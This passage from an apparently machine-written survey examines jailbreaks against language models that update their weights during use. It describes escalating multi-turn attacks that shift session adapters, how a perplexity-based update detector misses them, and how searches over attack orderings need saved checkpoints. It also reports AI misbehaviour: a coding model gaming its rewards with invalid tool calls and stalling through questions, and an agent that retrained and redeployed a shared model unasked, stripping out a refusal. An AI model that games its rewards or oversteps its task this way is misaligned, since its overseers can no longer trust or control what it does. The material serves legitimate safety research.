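To measure this, Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken replies to a set of 300 that people had labelled. Their judge marked all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. They then had a language model check whether each reply was a real answer, after telling it that some replies had been cut short. This check caught all 50 and raised accuracy to 92.3%.

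The paper reports that standard judges overestimate ASR by up to 13 points without this correction. In the test just described, the 13 points are a loss of accuracy, which was that large because one in seven of the test replies was broken. In a real experiment, the overestimate depends on how often the attack breaks the model. The success rates above already include the correction.

### Detecting a change in the weights

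The provider can compare the model before and after an update without looking at what caused it. Antonelli and colleagues propose a private list of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening of a compliant answer. For each one, the provider measures *perplexity*, which is low when the model finds a text predictable. If an update has made the model readier to comply, perplexity on these openings should drop. The detector computes

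d = (average drop in perplexity) / (standard deviation of the drops)

and flags the update if d exceeds a threshold set separately for each model.

On four models, the detector caught every few-shot attack in the held-out half of the data and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless updates. That half held only 50 harmless updates per model, so 2% is one update. The test also covered only attackers who didn't know the list and didn't try to evade the detector. Antonelli and colleagues expect that an attacker who guessed the list, or who trained with a penalty for changes of this kind, could probably get past it.

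### Updates that last for a session

None of these results shows whether small changes add up, because the weights were reset every time. The closest test so far is in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Its simulated chat service trains an adapter on each user message after answering it, keeps the adapter for the rest of the session and then discards it. The attacker sends 12 messages that escalate in small steps, as in Foot-In-The-Door. The service trains on the first 11 before answering the twelfth, the harmful request.

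Each sequence ran twice, once with updates and once with frozen weights. The attacker's messages were fixed in advance and identical in both runs, so the difference between the runs is the effect of turning updates on. This includes any effect on the target's earlier replies.

| Model | One reply, frozen | One reply, updating | Ten replies, frozen | Ten replies, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
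| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, updating the weights added 13 points with one reply and 22 with ten. Most of the gain disappeared in a control where the service answered the same attack messages but trained the model on other texts: harmless questions on the same topic, harmful questions on another topic, or unrelated harmless instructions. Most of the gain therefore required training on text that was both harmful and on the topic of the final request.

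The weight updates did not help ActorBreaker, whose questions mostly look innocent, or a method based on analogies. The messages that did shift the weights were openly harmful before the final request, and a safety classifier that read each message separately flagged all 100 sequences before that request, at message 6.6 on average. But the attacker had not tried to evade the classifier, and a provider would also need to know how many harmless conversations it stops.

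The perplexity detector did much worse. With its published threshold for Qwen3 8B, it flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, 73 of which had succeeded. This is probably because the updates made the model more likely to answer one particular request, while the detector looks for a consistent change across 100 different requests. When Feng, Qu and colleagues checked each update separately, the detector flagged 80% of the attack sessions, but also 81% of sessions built from ordinary users' messages.

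### Changes with no fixed end

At least one product already makes persistent updates to its model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding tool Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with its model, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing for regressions. A single user has much less influence on this shared model than on a private adapter, but the changes reach all its users.

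Even without an attacker, the model learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those cases instead of penalising them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. The company noticed both behaviours and changed the rewards.

Whether harmful text makes an adapting model more harmful depends on the update rule. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) studied a rule in which the model answers each question many times and is rewarded for matching its most common answer. They trained five small models on a stream of mathematics questions mixed with jailbreak prompts. The success rate of similar jailbreaks fell in 13 of 15 combinations of model and prompt set and rose in only one, from 82% to 94%.

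Khattar and colleagues conclude that this kind of training strengthens whichever behaviour already dominates, but one of their own results doesn't fit. Qwen2.5 0.5B gave harmful replies to 74% of one prompt set before training and 0% afterwards. Their account of the voting suggests that this happened because the program compares only the end of each reply. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful replies all end differently, so refusals can win the vote even when they are a minority. Adding harmless instruction-following prompts made all three models tested more likely to comply with jailbreaks. Adding jailbreaks also reduced mathematical ability somewhat. Llama 3.2 3B scored 31.5% on the mathematics test after ordinary training and 18.1% when the stream contained one set of jailbreaks.

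The best evidence of gradual drift comes from models that train on tasks they set themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared several such models before and after self-training and found lower safety scores afterwards in every case, even though nobody was attacking the models. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined during training, which suggests that many small losses added up. At least one of the two was a base model without the safety training of a finished assistant, so the trend may not carry over to deployed systems.

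Later studies extend this work but don't close the gap. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that agents that learn from rewarded rule-breaking quickly lose their initial restraint. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 800 steps and found that safety fell even when all their experience was harmless. *SEABench* (2026) argues that comparing an agent before and after self-modification, as Shao and colleagues did, doesn't establish that the modification caused a particular failure. Its own tests trace failures to their causes, but the agents it tests rewrite their files, memory and tools, not their weights.

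An agent may also retrain a model without being asked to. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, an experiment published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, one open model ran both a coding agent and the application that the agent maintained. When researchers asked the agent to fix the application's wrong answers, it fine-tuned the shared model and deployed the new version for both the application and future copies of itself. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when the software had an obvious fix. In further tests, such retraining removed a learned refusal and caused the model to memorise sensitive information that it could later reproduce. One maintenance session could therefore change the target model for every user in all later sessions.

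*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, has a model edit its weights directly. Stephen Downes's commentary of the same name (2026) explains that the researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter model a damaged copy of itself, and the model found and repaired the fault. Larger models were better at this.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run an optimised search over several sessions while the target's weights carry over from one to the next. Feng, Qu and colleagues used fixed sequences within one session, and the self-training studies had no attacker. Architectures with built-in fast weights, such as the one by Tandon and colleagues, also seem to have no published safety tests.

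### A toy model of drift

A toy model shows why accumulation needs its own test. Suppose a single number w measures how far a model has drifted from its original weights towards harmful behaviour. It starts at 0, and the model becomes harmful at 0.1. After each session,

w_(t+1) = a × w_t + d_t,

where the attacker chooses d_t but can't make it larger than 0.02. The factor a is the share of earlier drift that survives to the next session.

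| Sessions | a = 1 | a = 0.9 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| 7 | 0.140 | 0.104 | 0.061 |
| No limit | grows forever | approaches 0.200 | approaches 0.067 |

If nothing fades, five sessions are enough. If 10% fades each time, the attacker needs seven. With a = 0.7, the total can never exceed

0.02 + 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.7² × 0.02 + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.067,

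so the model stays below the threshold however long the attacker continues. The threshold is out of reach whenever a is 0.8 or less.

A test that resets the model after every session measures a drift of 0.02 and detects no problem, whatever the value of a. An alarm that checks each update separately and goes off at 0.05 would also fail to go off as the total drift passed 0.1.

Fading also weakens useful learning. With a = 0.7, only 17% of what the model learned in a session remains five sessions later.

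### What a real bound would need

Some fast-weight designs have an update of nearly this form. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, use

S_t = (1 − η_t λ_t) × S_(t−1) + η_t × x_t r_t^T,

where S is a grid of fast weights, x_t represents the preceding text and r_t is the error in the model's latest prediction. The first term shrinks the old state, as a does in the toy model, and the second writes something new. But the design allows λ_t to be zero, in which case this term doesn't shrink anything. The size of the new write also depends on the current state, because the prediction error does. In the toy model, the limit of 0.02 holds by assumption. Here a developer would have to enforce it, for instance by cutting every update down to a maximum size.

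Even then, the bound would limit the size of the weight change, not its effect on behaviour. A real network has many weights rather than a single number w, so a large change in one direction may be harmless while a tiny one in another may remove a refusal, as the few-shot attacks suggest. A guarantee therefore has to show that every set of weights the attacker can reach is safe. The p in MTCR's per-turn bound would also have to hold for every such set.

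Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, tackle this directly. They look for a region T around the current weights in which every point provably meets a requirement:

for every θ′ in T, E[ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ

Here φ is a penalty, such as the error rate on a task, E averages it over a stated distribution of inputs x and correct outputs y, and δ is the permitted level. If an update lands outside T, the system moves the weights to a nearby point inside. In the toy model, this would mean, for example, returning w to 0.09 whenever an update pushed it past that value. The guarantee then holds for any number of updates in any order, whoever chose the training data, and does not require the effects of earlier updates to fade.

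The guarantee is about an average, though, so like C3LLM's intervals it doesn't rule out a few inputs that always produce a harmful reply. Finding the largest safe region is also intractable, so the method uses simpler shapes, and a region that is too small limits how much the model can learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image recognition, hate-speech classification and adaptation to several languages, but open-ended conversation would need a far more complicated φ.

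### Searching when every trial changes the target

With frozen weights, order matters only through the conversation. When the weights change too, each update starts from wherever the last one ended, so the same messages in a different order can produce a different model. Feng, Qu and colleagues rearranged the 11 messages before the final request. These are the average success rates over their four models, with ten replies per goal:

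| Order of the messages | Frozen | Updating | Gain from updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, escalating | 43.8% | 66.0% | 22.3 points |
| Random | 27.3% | 46.3% | 19.0 points |
| Reversed | 17.5% | 26.8% | 9.3 points |

Most of the effect of message order also appears with frozen weights, so it comes from the conversation itself. But reversing the message order also cut the gain from updating the weights by more than half. Eleven messages can be arranged in about 40 million orders, and the experiment tested very few of them.

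To compare two continuations fairly, a tester has to start both from the same weights, which means saving a copy (a *checkpoint*) and reloading it before each trial. With checkpoints, trying four possible sessions at each of five steps takes 1,364 sessions, the same count as for DialTree's full tree. Without them, the tester has to run each of the 1,024 complete histories from the beginning, which takes 5,120 sessions. If the update changes all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, one checkpoint takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and saving one at each of the tree's 341 branching points takes about 48 terabytes. A tester who finishes one branch before starting the next needs only five checkpoints at a time. If the update changes only an adapter, each checkpoint is usually a small fraction of the size, which makes the search much more practical.

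Feng, Qu and colleagues showed why a transcript is no longer enough to recreate the target. They combined histories and adapters from different runs of Qwen3 8B. When they sent the same final request in an empty conversation, the original model gave a harmful reply within ten tries for 5% of goals, compared with 35% for the model with the adapter from the attack. A service that cleared the context at the end of a session but kept the adapter would therefore carry part of the attack into the next session.

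In principle, a tester who has the starting weights and the exact update procedure can rebuild the state by replaying the transcript. That procedure includes details that a chat log doesn't show, such as where one training batch ends and the next begins, any random choices, and the running averages that many training methods keep between updates. Small numerical differences between machines can also grow over many updates. Published descriptions may also be too incomplete to reproduce a system from. *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) reports that Titans, a Google design with a memory that learns during use, was hard to reproduce because of missing code and ambiguities in the original description.

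If a provider trains one shared model on all users' conversations, as Cursor does, the history that produced the current weights also includes other users' conversations, which an outside tester cannot see or replay.
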